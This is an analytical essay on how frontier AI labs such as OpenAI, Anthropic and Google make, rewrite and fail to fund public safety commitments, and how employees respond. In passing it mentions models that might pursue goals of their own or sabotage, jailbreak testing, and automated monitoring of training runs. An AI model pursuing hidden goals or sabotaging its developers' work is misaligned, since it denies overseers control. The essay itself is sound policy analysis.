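# Safety Commitments and Corporate Conduct at Frontier AI Labs, and How Employees Respond to Reversals

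## What AI labs promise and what holds them to it

Frontier AI labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, make public safety commitments about what they will and will not do. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Their commitments include which tests a model must pass before release, how customers may use it, and how the company will protect its weights (the files that make up a trained model). For years almost no law dealt specifically with these models, so the labs largely wrote their own rules.

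A statement of this sort is a commitment whether or not any law enforces it. The strictest kind is a red line, a use or action that a lab says it will refuse whatever the price or pressure. When a lab's conduct or new wording appears to abandon an earlier commitment, observers and staff call it a reversal, sometimes correctly. In 2026 commercial and government pressure tested many of these commitments at once, and some employees responded with petitions, resignations and disclosures. Whether their objections were justified usually depended on what the lab had promised, in what kind of document, and who could hold the lab to it.

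### Seven kinds of commitment, from loose to binding

The loosest kind of promise is a mission statement or list of principles. In the notice announcing the price of its public share offering, Anthropic (2026) described its mission as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, "for the long-term benefit of humanity". It would be very hard to show that any particular product launch violated this mission.

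A lab's usage policy sets out what customers may do with its models. Anthropic's policy, for instance, bars customers from using Claude to help make biological or chemical weapons. Such a policy binds the customer more than the lab, which writes the rules, enforces them and can grant exceptions.

Safety frameworks commit the lab itself, at least on paper, to safeguards matched to its models' dangerous capabilities. The two well-known examples are OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). One threshold in Anthropic's policy covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and deploy a chemical or biological weapon capable of catastrophic damage. Anthropic commits to maintaining protections for such models, including automatically filtering dangerous requests and paying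 outsiders who find ways around the filters.

Voluntary pledges to a government come next. On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that President Trump called the one-page document "morally binding". It provides for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, also described it as voluntary. It is debatable whether such a pledge belongs above a safety framework. Breaking a promise to a president is more intimidating than breaking one published on a company website, but a one-page accord omits most of what a framework of about twenty pages spells out.

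A contract term is the first kind of promise that a court will ordinarily enforce. The most important example here is the "any lawful use" clause, which lets a government customer use a model for anything the law allows. The Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) sought such terms in 2026, and Anthropic refused them. Contracts can also include a lab's red lines, but normally only the parties can enforce them, so the public has no claim if the lab and its customer agree to ignore a breach.

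A corporate charter sets the duties of the people who run the company. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing a US company makes before it sells shares to the public, lists the company as "Anthropic, PBC", a Delaware public benefit corporation. Delaware law requires the directors of such a company to balance the stockholders' financial interests against a public benefit named in the charter, but only stockholders with a large enough holding can sue over that duty. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, after reading the filing closely, that the founders will largely run the company through a special class of share, and that they and the employees together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the outside body Anthropic created to help guard its mission.

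Statute is the most binding constraint on AI labs. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, became law in 2025. *California's SB 53*, a guide from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, describes it as the first state statute aimed specifically at frontier AI. The act requires large developers to "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. According to a staff analysis for the California Legislature, a developer that fails to comply with its own framework can face a civil penalty. However, Anthropic states in its Responsible Scaling Policy that it addresses SB 53's specific requirements in separate compliance documents, so California can't necessarily enforce what the better-known policy says.

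### Five questions to ask of any commitment

A document's label is only a rough guide to how strongly it binds a lab, because a vague statute can bind less than a precise company policy. Five questions are a better guide.

Anthropic's policy ranges from very specific to very vague. The company promises to share its unredacted Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models, with at least 200 employees, and anyone with the distribution list could check that. Elsewhere it recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that catastrophe is unlikely. Anthropic admits that developers may differ greatly on what counts as a good risk assessment.

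Many commitments apply only once some condition is met. The Biden White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies in 2023, and *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) reports that the first round, which seven companies signed that July, covered only models more powerful overall than the industry's current frontier. A company could release a model just below that threshold without being bound by them. Whether a condition is met can also depend on the company's own judgement. In an appendix, Anthropic promises to delay development as needed to contain catastrophic risk if it reaches a certain level of capability and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon follow. It warns there that it will often lack the information to know whether one will.

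At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated safety official, the Responsible Scaling Officer, propose changes to the policy. The board approves them after consulting the Trust, and the company must publish the new text by the day it takes effect, with a log of the differences. This is a real procedure, but the company or a body it created controls every step, whereas a lab that wants to change SB 53 has to persuade a legislature. The policy went through nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026.

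Often only a lab's employees can see a breach. Anthropic lets employees report suspected noncompliance anonymously, promises to protect them from retaliation, and commissions an outside review about once a year. That review checks whether the company followed its procedures, not whether the results were safe. Anthropic must also obtain a full external review of a Risk Report when the report covers models above a high capability threshold and the public version omits information that a reasonable outside researcher would consider important. In other cases, the Trust can request an outside review of all or part of a report, but the company may keep that review private.

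A court could not award anything for a breach of the White House accord. SB 53 sets a maximum fine of $1 million per violation. Lawmakers had cut that from $10 million, according to another analysis for the California Legislature, and had also exempted reasonable statements made in good faith from the ban on misleading ones. Anthropic reported revenue of $17.0 billion for the third quarter of 2026, or about $1 million every eight minutes. Fines for several violations would add up, and an enforcement action would bring bad publicity, but the fine alone is unlikely to deter a large lab.

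### Four ways conduct can part from words

A company may openly break a promise that is still in force, for example by releasing an untested model after saying it would test every model before release. Or it may rewrite the promise first and then do what the old text forbade. It may also narrow the promise in a contract. Suppose a lab tells the public that it will not allow surveillance of citizens, then signs a contract that rules out only *unlawful* surveillance. The public statement has not changed, but the customer may conduct any surveillance the law permits. Finally, a company may never carry out the promise, as when it announces a safety team or a yearly report but assigns no money or people to it.

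These reversals require different evidence to prove, though critics tend to call them all broken promises and their effect on the public can be the same. Two dated versions of a policy are enough to show a rewrite. To show narrowing, someone has to see the contract, which may be secret. Failure to carry out a promise is hardest to prove when the promise has no deadline, because the company can always answer that the work is under way. Confusing these categories also helps companies defend themselves. If a critic accuses a lab of breaching a policy that it has actually loosened, the lab can truthfully say that it fully complies with the current version.

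A lab that rewrites its safety policy is not always acting in bad faith. Policies written in 2023 relied on guesses about models that nobody had built yet, and some of those guesses were poor. In 2024 Anthropic lengthened one interval between comprehensive model assessments from three months to six, saying that the shorter interval had pushed teams to run tests often instead of improving them. The change loosened the policy, but it may also have improved safety.

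Anthropic's complete rewrite of its RSP in February 2026 is a harder case. Anthropic (2026) presented it as a way to reinforce what had worked and improve what had not. Earlier versions had committed the company to reduce its own models' risks to an acceptable level whatever its rivals did. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", but conceded that this situation had not yet arisen. The new version also added duties. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance research institute, points out that the Risk Reports must explain the company's reasons for going ahead. The board and the Trust must approve if those reasons rest partly on how little risk Anthropic adds to what already exists.

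The argument about competition is serious, and Anthropic may well believe it, but sincerity does not settle whether outsiders have lost a protection. A promise to hold back regardless of rivals matters only when rivals are not holding back, so dropping it for that reason removes it in the case it was written for. It helps to ask whether the company announced the change before it needed the extra freedom, and whether what it added would prevent anything that the old text would have prevented.

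### When a promise is credible

Economists call a commitment credible when the party that made it will still want to keep it once the moment of temptation comes. In its simplest form, a promise holds when

(chance of detection × penalty) + lost staff and trust > gain from breaking it.

In an example with invented numbers, a lab has promised six weeks of outside testing before each release. Skipping the tests would let it launch ahead of a rival and earn an extra $150 million. There is a 25% chance that a regulator finds out and imposes a $40 million penalty, and the lab expects to lose $100 million as employees resign and customers leave.

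| Invented case | Detection × penalty | Lost staff and trust | Total cost | Against a gain of $150m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 25% × $40m = $10m | $100m | $110m | Promise fails |
| Penalty ten times larger | 25% × $400m = $100m | $100m | $200m | Promise holds |
| More staff ready to resign | 25% × $40m = $10m | $160m | $170m | Promise holds |
| Lab rewrites the promise first | No breach, so no penalty | $60m | $60m | Promise fails |

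The last row shows why rewriting a promise is attractive. It removes the legal penalty and probably reduces the anger, since the lab has at least been open about the change. The sum also explains how a promise can weaken even if its wording stays the same. A young company with few customers gives up little by promising to delay a release, but once each week of delay costs a lot of money, the same promise needs much stronger support.

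The formula is crude. Lost trust also depends on detection, because a breach drives people away only if they hear about it. And people who run labs may care about safety for its own sake, in which case they gain less from breaking the promise than the revenue figures suggest. Outsiders cannot observe that motive directly, so they look for evidence of it in what labs give up.

### Exit, voice and loyalty

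Employees control much of what a lab stands to lose by breaking a commitment. The standard account of their choices is the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), which examines how people respond when a firm, organisation or state gets worse. They can leave (exit), or they can object and try to change things (voice). Managers listen more readily to people who might leave. But if leaving is too easy, those who care most about quality go first, and the organisation loses the people who would have complained loudest. Loyalty, in Hirschman's sense, is an attachment that delays exit and so gives voice time to work.

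Two of Hirschman's observations fit AI labs closely. The first is that nobody can fully leave an organisation whose harms reach everyone. A researcher who believes that a lab's models endanger the public faces the same danger after resigning, with less say over it. This is a good reason to stay, but it never stops applying, because the worse things become, the more a decent insider seems to be needed. The second is about American officials who privately opposed the Vietnam War but did not resign. Their colleagues came to treat them as the resident doubters, listened politely and discounted what they said.

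Researchers at frontier labs may have more leverage than most employees. Few people know how to train the largest models, replacements are slow to find, and someone who leaves may take what they know to a competitor. Staff are also the people most likely to notice a breach, so they can raise both the chance that it is detected and the harm to the lab if it is. This leverage may not last. One of the capability thresholds in Anthropic's policy is a model that could replace all of the company's researchers and research engineers at competitive cost. A lab that reached this threshold would have less to fear from a walkout just when, by its own account, the risks had grown.

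Money may weaken the leverage sooner. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, and its roughly 5,300 employees reportedly held a combined $232 billion in equity, according to Compton (2026), in *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*. That averages about $44 million each, though holdings must vary enormously. An employee who publicly accuses the company of breaking its word may lower the value of their own and their colleagues' shares. Someone who resigns may forfeit unvested shares, which employees earn only by staying.

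Wealth can also make employees more outspoken, since people who no longer need a salary have less to lose by being blunt. Or they may leave, a possibility Palazzolo raised in *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* Much depends on when they can sell their shares. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reported that insiders still had billions of shares locked up after the offering, and that the stock, which opened at $111.50, closed its second day at $88.30. Until the restrictions lift, those insiders cannot spend this wealth, and bad news about the company could shrink it.

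## How published commitments are rewritten

A lab usually suffers less for rewriting a promise than for breaking it. Since January 2024, Google and Anthropic have each loosened or removed one of the industry's best-known commitments, and OpenAI has loosened or removed two. In three of the four cases, the company cited competition as part of its reason. The changes vary widely in size, and press coverage overstated one of them.

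### Google's weapons pledge

In June 2018, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published a list of AI applications that the company would not design or deploy, after employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used Google's AI to analyse drone footage. The list covered weapons and other technologies whose principal purpose was "to cause or directly facilitate injury to people", surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms", and technologies that went against widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. It also covered technologies likely to cause overall harm, except where Google believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks.

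The pledge did not rule out all military work. In the same post, Pichai wrote that Google would keep working with governments and armed forces on cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue, and warned that the list might change. In December 2022 the Pentagon chose Google as one of four suppliers for a cloud computing contract worth up to $9 billion. The principles did not clearly forbid this work.

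On 4 February 2025 Google removed its entire list of AI applications it would not pursue, and its new principles rule out no specific application. Google instead promises "appropriate human oversight" and due diligence to align its work with social responsibility and widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Human rights therefore changed from a limit on what Google would build to one of several considerations. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, explained the change in a blog post about Google's annual report on responsible AI. They described a global competition for AI leadership, argued that democracies should lead it, and called on companies and governments with shared values to build AI that, among other things, "supports national security".

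Human Rights Watch read the change as a sign that Google was willing to develop AI for weapons. Margaret Mitchell, who once co-led Google's ethical AI team, told Bloomberg that the company would probably now deploy technology that can kill people. Both were predictions, and the deleted sentence doesn't prove them. But someone who objected to a weapons project in 2019 could cite a written promise that no longer existed when Google negotiated its 2026 deal with the Pentagon.

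### OpenAI's ban on military use

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy prohibited activity with a high risk of physical harm, and listed "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as separate examples. The replacement prohibited using the service to harm oneself or others and gave developing or using weapons as one example, but no longer mentioned "military and warfare". An army's logistics office, which the old wording excluded, could now be a customer.

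OpenAI described the new version as clearer and easier to read. The Intercept reported the deletion two days later. An OpenAI spokesperson told the outlet that the company wanted universal principles that were easy to remember and apply, such as "Don't harm others". The following week at Davos, Anna Makanju, then OpenAI's vice-president of global affairs, gave a different explanation. She said the old text had been "essentially a blanket prohibition on military", and that many people thought it ruled out work OpenAI considered worthwhile. The company was already building cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

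Makanju's explanation is more convincing, because a change made only for readability would not have let in a new class of customer. It also partly justifies the change, since a ban that treats a military hospital and a targeting cell alike is badly drawn. But OpenAI could have kept a ban on combat use and permitted the rest. The safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf told The Intercept that the old policy had clearly disallowed military use, while the new one stressed flexibility and compliance with the law. A rule against "weapons" doesn't obviously cover intelligence analysis or the selection of targets. In December 2024 OpenAI announced a partnership with the defence company Anduril to improve defences against drones. That partnership would have been very hard to justify under the old wording.

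### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) of September 2023 set out a series of AI Safety Levels, each a set of safeguards that models above a certain capability would need. According to GovAI, Anthropic would pause development and deployment if the safeguards were not ready before a model reached the next level. In May 2025, Anthropic still described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that would keep risks acceptable. The February 2026 version has no such sentence. Anthropic now writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally," referring to the safeguards it thinks the whole industry needs.

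The old promise had exceptions too. In the first version, GovAI notes, Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a clearly bad actor was scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. The second version, released 13 months later in October 2024, extended the exception to ordinary competition. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections, though it would then press the US government to act. Both exceptions were easy to miss, and the second was in a footnote.

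Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, concedes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the old one misled people. He writes that it was easy to get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that the company was responsible for that impression.

| | Versions 1.0 to 2.2 | Version 3.0 onwards |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards fall behind capabilities | Anthropic pauses until they catch up | No general duty to pause |
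| What rivals' conduct changes | Careless rivals could excuse weaker safeguards | Anthropic must delay if it has a clear lead, or if every rival at its level has strong safeguards and it does not |
| Existing protections against chemical and biological misuse | Required | Still required, whatever rivals do |
| Security against theft of the weights by states | Expected at a higher level, never fully defined | A recommendation to the whole industry |
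| Public reporting | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | Overall Risk Reports every three to six months, also covering some unreleased models |

The two conditions for a delay leave a large gap between them. If Anthropic is level with three rivals and one of them takes few precautions, neither condition applies, because Anthropic has no clear lead and can't say that every rival has strong safeguards. Yet this is close to the situation Anthropic gave as its reason for the rewrite. Anthropic also promises a "significant effort" to match any better safeguard that a rival finds at similar cost, but not necessarily to delay anything in the meantime.

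In exchange, Anthropic added the Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of dated safety goals. It calls these goals "nonbinding but publicly-declared" and grades its own progress on them. They have had some effect. One goal was to build an internal method of finding jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) that was at least as good as the combined efforts of the outsiders Anthropic pays to find them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company finished this on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. It had only "moderate confidence" that it would succeed, so the target was not trivial.

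The two GovAI analysts disliked the rewrite at first but warmed to it on closer reading, mostly because of these additions. They still thought Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum budget for the Roadmap or a board vote before deploying its most capable models.

No later version has restored the pause. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it could still pause whenever it saw fit, but was not required to. Another update that month strengthened outside oversight by letting the Long-Term Benefit Trust request external reviews and approve the reviewers. The July update, version 3.4, weakened oversight by requiring Anthropic to share unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 people, instead of all staff with regular clearance. Anthropic cited the sensitivity of the material and the company's growth. Version 3.4 was still current when Anthropic updated its policy page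 on 2 December 2026.

### OpenAI's competitor clause

In December 2023, OpenAI adopted its first Preparedness Framework, a beta that graded models as low, medium, high or critical risk (OpenAI, 2023). OpenAI would deploy a model only if the risk left after safeguards was medium or lower, and would develop it further only if that risk was high or lower. The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), replaced the four grades with two thresholds, High and Critical. Before release, a model with High capability in a tracked area, such as biology or cybersecurity, needs safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk. A model with Critical capability also needs them during development.

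The second version also allows OpenAI to lower its requirements in a capability area if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability in that area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

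Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing a model it judged a "critical risk" if a rival had done so, whereas it had previously refused to release anything above "medium risk". The comparison is a little unfair because the old limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, while the new labels describe what a model could do without them. A model with High capability and good safeguards might have passed under both versions. However, OpenAI did stop tracking persuasion as a severe risk, and relies instead on its terms of service, which restrict the use of its models in political campaigns and lobbying.

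The greater weakness is that the clause lets the least careful company lower the standard for everyone else. If one lab releases a dangerous model with almost no safeguards, a second may relax its own until they are only somewhat better, and a third may then do the same in response to the second. Each can truthfully say that it is more careful than the company it responded to. The requirement not to add to overall risk should prevent this, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met that requirement. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Stein-Perlman (2025) found the new structure more sensible than the old one and welcomed its attention to misaligned models inside the company, but concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI did not say how confident it had to be that a safeguard worked.

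A third version is on the way. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it would "evolve" the framework. It cited a security incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and early evidence that its coming model Astra might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had become the company's first model at that level, and still linked to the framework of April 2025. At the end of September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was still "working on a framework" for the evidence it should have before continuing a major training run.

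Unlike the four earlier changes, this rewrite seems so far to be making the rules stricter. OpenAI extended automated monitoring to all training and testing in which its more capable models use tools, and estimated that this adds roughly 20% to the compute used by the activity being monitored. OpenAI expects staff to pause the work if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false. It also told the public that a rewrite was coming, which Google had not done in 2025. But OpenAI was deciding what a Critical model required when it already had one, and the purpose of writing a framework in advance is to settle such questions before there is a product to delay.

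### Thresholds that moved as models approached them

A lab can keep every promised safeguard and still loosen its policy by changing the point at which those safeguards are required. Anthropic has several times revised its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, and outsiders can follow the changes because the company logs them.

In March 2025 Anthropic set two thresholds. A model would cross the lower one if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Anthropic would then have to write an "affirmative case", a document identifying the main risks from a model pursuing goals of its own and explaining how the company had dealt with them. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower threshold, but that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult". It published a report on the model's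 sabotage risk anyway. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its safety policy removed the lower threshold and the duty to write an affirmative case.

The only remaining threshold was AI that could compress two years of progress into one. In April Anthropic specified that this meant overall progress in AI capabilities, not the productivity of its researchers. This is a harder test to meet, because doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double the pace of progress. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling that pace would mean a gain of roughly 81 times in one year. In July Anthropic narrowed the definition again. AI that only keeps progress steady does not meet the threshold, even if progress would have slowed sharply without it.

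Both the April and July changes narrowed the definition when Anthropic was close to the threshold. Anthropic called the April change a clarification, and the July change has a rationale, because the threshold is meant to catch runaway acceleration. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access to unpublished data and thought it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the threshold (METR, 2026, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports METR's calculation that Anthropic's private figures implied a speed-up of 1.97 times, against a threshold of 2. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic, though, leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

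Then in November Anthropic declared the threshold met, based on what it expected from future models. That counts against the suspicion that it kept moving the threshold to avoid ever meeting it. Oddly, though, it made the declaration in an amendment to its share prospectus, and Zinner found no separate notice in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

Some earlier changes were smaller. In 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval between tests after a round that it admitted finishing three days late. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. On 14 May 2025 it amended a footnote so that its next security standard no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders, meaning skilled employees who might steal a model. It put that standard into effect the same month. Karnofsky recalls that some people at Anthropic had believed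 the standard would cover such employees, and thinks this was never realistic in the time available. He may well be right, but outsiders who relied on the earlier text had almost no time to object.

Anthropic at least keeps a record of its policy changes, while readers of Google's and OpenAI's policies had to compare the old and new pages themselves or wait for a journalist to do it.

### Would a pause by one company help?

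The main defence of these rewrites is that if a careful lab stops alone, less careful ones take over. On this view, a pause reduces total risk only if the lab removes more risk than it adds by giving up its influence. If four other companies will build the same model six months later, the first lab removes little risk by pausing. It also loses the revenue and the access to frontier models that it uses for safety research, and some of its standing with governments.

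Karnofsky expects others to see a unilateral pause as crying wolf, because he thinks there is a wide grey zone in which a lab can no longer show that a model is safe but can't show that it is dangerous either. Anthropic switched on stronger protections against biological misuse in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low. Nine months later, after an expensive controlled trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company that halted on evidence of this kind would have trouble persuading a sceptical government to halt everyone else. By contrast, GovAI's analysts thought a pause would have been a credible sign that Anthropic took the risks seriously and could have galvanised others to act, although they had always doubted that Anthropic would do it.

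In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), listed the company's decision to slow down that November among its voluntary actions. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) noted that the announcement came amid mounting criticism from the AI safety community.

One difficulty with the argument is that every lab can use it. Each believes it is more careful than at least one rival, so the argument gives each a reason to continue rather than stop first. Promises that depend on other companies can still work, as arms-reduction agreements between countries do, but only if each side can see what the others are doing. Anthropic admits that it often won't know. A lab that sincerely holds this view should therefore want rules that bind everyone, and GovAI complained in early 2026 that Anthropic's lobbying fell short of what its own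 argument implied. Amodei's November essay partly answers the complaint. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists its proposed principles for legislation, which include compulsory risk assessments, outside evaluators with the same access as employees, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself.

The other defence is that companies wrote the early rules in ignorance. This is largely true for tests and technical standards. Anthropic found its preset capability levels far more ambiguous than it had expected, and it cites a RAND report which concluded that the highest grade of security for model weights is "currently not possible". The defence is weaker for the pause, because it was foreseeable before the models of 2026 that competitors might rush ahead. METR's first post about scaling policies, in 2023, raised that problem and proposed an escape clause, on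 the condition that a company using it should tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its scaling was no longer safe. Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea, also writes that the poor prospects for regulation were not a recent discovery.

Critics reply that a promise constrains nothing if the company revises it as soon as it begins to bind. The history of Anthropic's policy supports this only in part, because the policy did constrain the company for years. Karnofsky says that Anthropic would not have made its models as resistant to jailbreaks without the policy, which forced busy teams across the company to build filters into their products, handle customers' complaints about the filters and decide on requests for exemptions.

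The next level would have been much harder to meet. Karnofsky says people generally understood the old policy to require protection against state-backed thieves once AI could dramatically accelerate AI research. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability of reaching such capabilities within two years, and Karnofsky saw no way to be ready without a pause that might last years. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and less than nine months later declared the successor threshold met. The two thresholds are not identical, and the declaration concerned expected models, so the old policy might not have stopped anything yet. Still, Anthropic kept the promise when doing so required engineering time, but withdrew it before it could threaten the company's competitive position.

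The company's best answer is that the old policy also discouraged honesty. If admitting that a model has crossed a threshold means halting the business, the people who assess the model will be under pressure to find that it hasn't. The November declaration fits this account, since Anthropic announced a crossing it could have kept disputing. But it did so in a prospectus, where omitting something that matters to investors can bring lawsuits, so the softer policy may not be the only reason for the announcement. The rewrite also left some temptation in place. It lets Anthropic justify going ahead partly by arguing that it adds little to the risk rivals already create, which gives the company a reason to find that its own share is small.

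Karnofsky says it should be "hard to change good policies for bad reasons", but not hard to change them in general. A waiting period would help. Anthropic can put a looser version of its policy into force on the day it publishes it, so critics can respond only afterwards. If changes that loosen the policy took effect after three months, or applied only to models whose training had not yet begun, the company could still correct mistakes but would find it harder to rewrite a rule to suit the model it was about to release.

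## Whether promises hold when they cost time or money

A lab can also leave the wording of a promise unchanged but not commit the resources needed to keep it. The clearest examples from 2023 to 2025 involved computing power, launch dates and testing time, all of which are scarce in a company racing its rivals. The record improved in the second half of 2026, when OpenAI stopped training twice and held back a model it had planned to release, and Anthropic postponed work on its next model. These steps delayed both companies' work, but very little of what they did was clearly required by a published rule.

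### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team, led by Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, and the researcher Jan Leike. The team had four years to work out how people could control AI far more capable than themselves. OpenAI promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date", meaning a fifth of the computing power the company had obtained or contracted for by that summer.

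The team lasted ten months. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the remaining members into other research groups. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". A few days later, Fortune, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, reported that its allocation had never come close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for more processors.

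Fortune's sources also said that nobody had explained how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% of the 2023 total every year, 5% a year for four years, or a small share at first with most of it at the end. On the last reading, OpenAI had until July 2027 to deliver and could not have been in breach in May 2024. But it had just dissolved the team, so it is hard to see how it still intended to deliver.

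The pledge was also smaller than it sounded, because it referred to a fixed amount of computing power in an industry where capacity was growing very fast. Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI had 100 units of capacity in the first year and tripled it annually. Over four years it would have 4,000 unit-years. A fifth of the original capacity, supplied every year, comes to 80, or 2% of the total. If the team got a twentieth of the original capacity each year, its share would be 0.5%. So OpenAI appears to have withheld the computing power while it was still a large share of capacity, although it would have become a small share within a few years. No contract or law gave the team a claim to it, and only OpenAI's internal allocation records could show exactly how large the shortfall was.

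### Safety reports that came after the model

The commitments that AI companies made to the White House in July 2023 included publishing a report with every significant new model, covering its capabilities, limits and safety test results. Such a report takes days or weeks to write, and a company in a hurry may have the model ready before the report.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the usual name for a report on a model's safety testing. The company said it had tested the model for safety, but that the release was "experimental" and documentation would follow when the model became generally available. It published a short model card about three weeks later and a fuller version at the end of April. By then anyone with a Google account had been able to use the model for a month. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing Google of breaking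 a safety pledge it had made at an international summit in Seoul in 2024.

Google's defence is somewhat persuasive for an experimental release to a few hundred testers, but much less so when the release is open to the public and the company advertises it as its most intelligent model. A safety report is meant to let outsiders judge a model's risks in time to influence how people use it, and calling a launch experimental does not lower those risks.

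Other labs published safety documentation even later, or not at all. When OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025, it said there would be no separate safety report because the model was not at the frontier. The wording of the 2023 commitments gave this argument some support, since they covered only models more powerful than the existing frontier. xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 and published its model card six weeks later, on 20 August. It could hardly make the same argument, because it had described Grok 4 at release as the most intelligent model in the world.

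California has since turned part of this promise into law. Since January 2026, SB 53 has required developers of frontier models to publish a transparency report by the day they deploy a new model. The act does not treat sharing a model mainly for development or evaluation as deployment, so a company might again label a release "experimental." But it would have trouble persuading a court that a free release to the general public was mainly an evaluation.

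### Less time for testing

Cuts to testing are harder to establish than delays to documents, because they usually become public only when testers talk to journalists. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had compressed safety tests for GPT-4o into one week that May, and had invited staff to a launch party before the results were in. OpenAI said it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

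In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing eight people, reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to assess its newest models, compared with months for earlier ones. One person who had tested GPT-4 said they had six months, and that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months in. Some testers of o3, which OpenAI was about to release, had less than a week. OpenAI said it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them.

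Automation can shorten a test without weakening it, especially when the test consists of thousands of standard questions. It is less able to replace the work the GPT-4 tester recalled, which presumably took two months because people were trying things nobody had thought to put on a list. But OpenAI had promised to test without specifying a minimum number of days, and it did test. A lab that commits to an activity without fixing the amount can do less of it under pressure and still truthfully say it kept its word.

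### Nonprofit control of OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it created a company under the nonprofit to raise money, with two protections for the original mission. The nonprofit's board controlled the company, and investors' returns were capped, with anything above the cap going to the nonprofit. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they invested.

By late 2024 this arrangement had put billions of dollars of investment at risk. Investors who put in $6.6 billion that October could ask for their money back if OpenAI did not restructure within two years. On 27 December OpenAI published a plan to turn the business into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer control. The nonprofit would receive shares and spend the proceeds on charitable work in areas such as health and education. The following spring SoftBank, a Japanese investment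 group, agreed to invest up to $40 billion, but said it could reduce that to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of 2025.

Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who now runs the rival xAI, was already suing to stop the change. In April 2025 twelve former OpenAI employees asked the court to accept a brief in the case. They argued that removing the nonprofit's control would "fundamentally violate" OpenAI's mission, and that the company had used that control to recruit people, themselves included, who might otherwise have worked elsewhere. They also cited a promise in OpenAI's 2018 charter to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-minded project that came close to building human-level AI before OpenAI did. A board answering to investors would find that promise very hard to keep. Later that month more than 30 people, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and several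 former employees, wrote to the attorneys general of California and Delaware asking them to block the plan.

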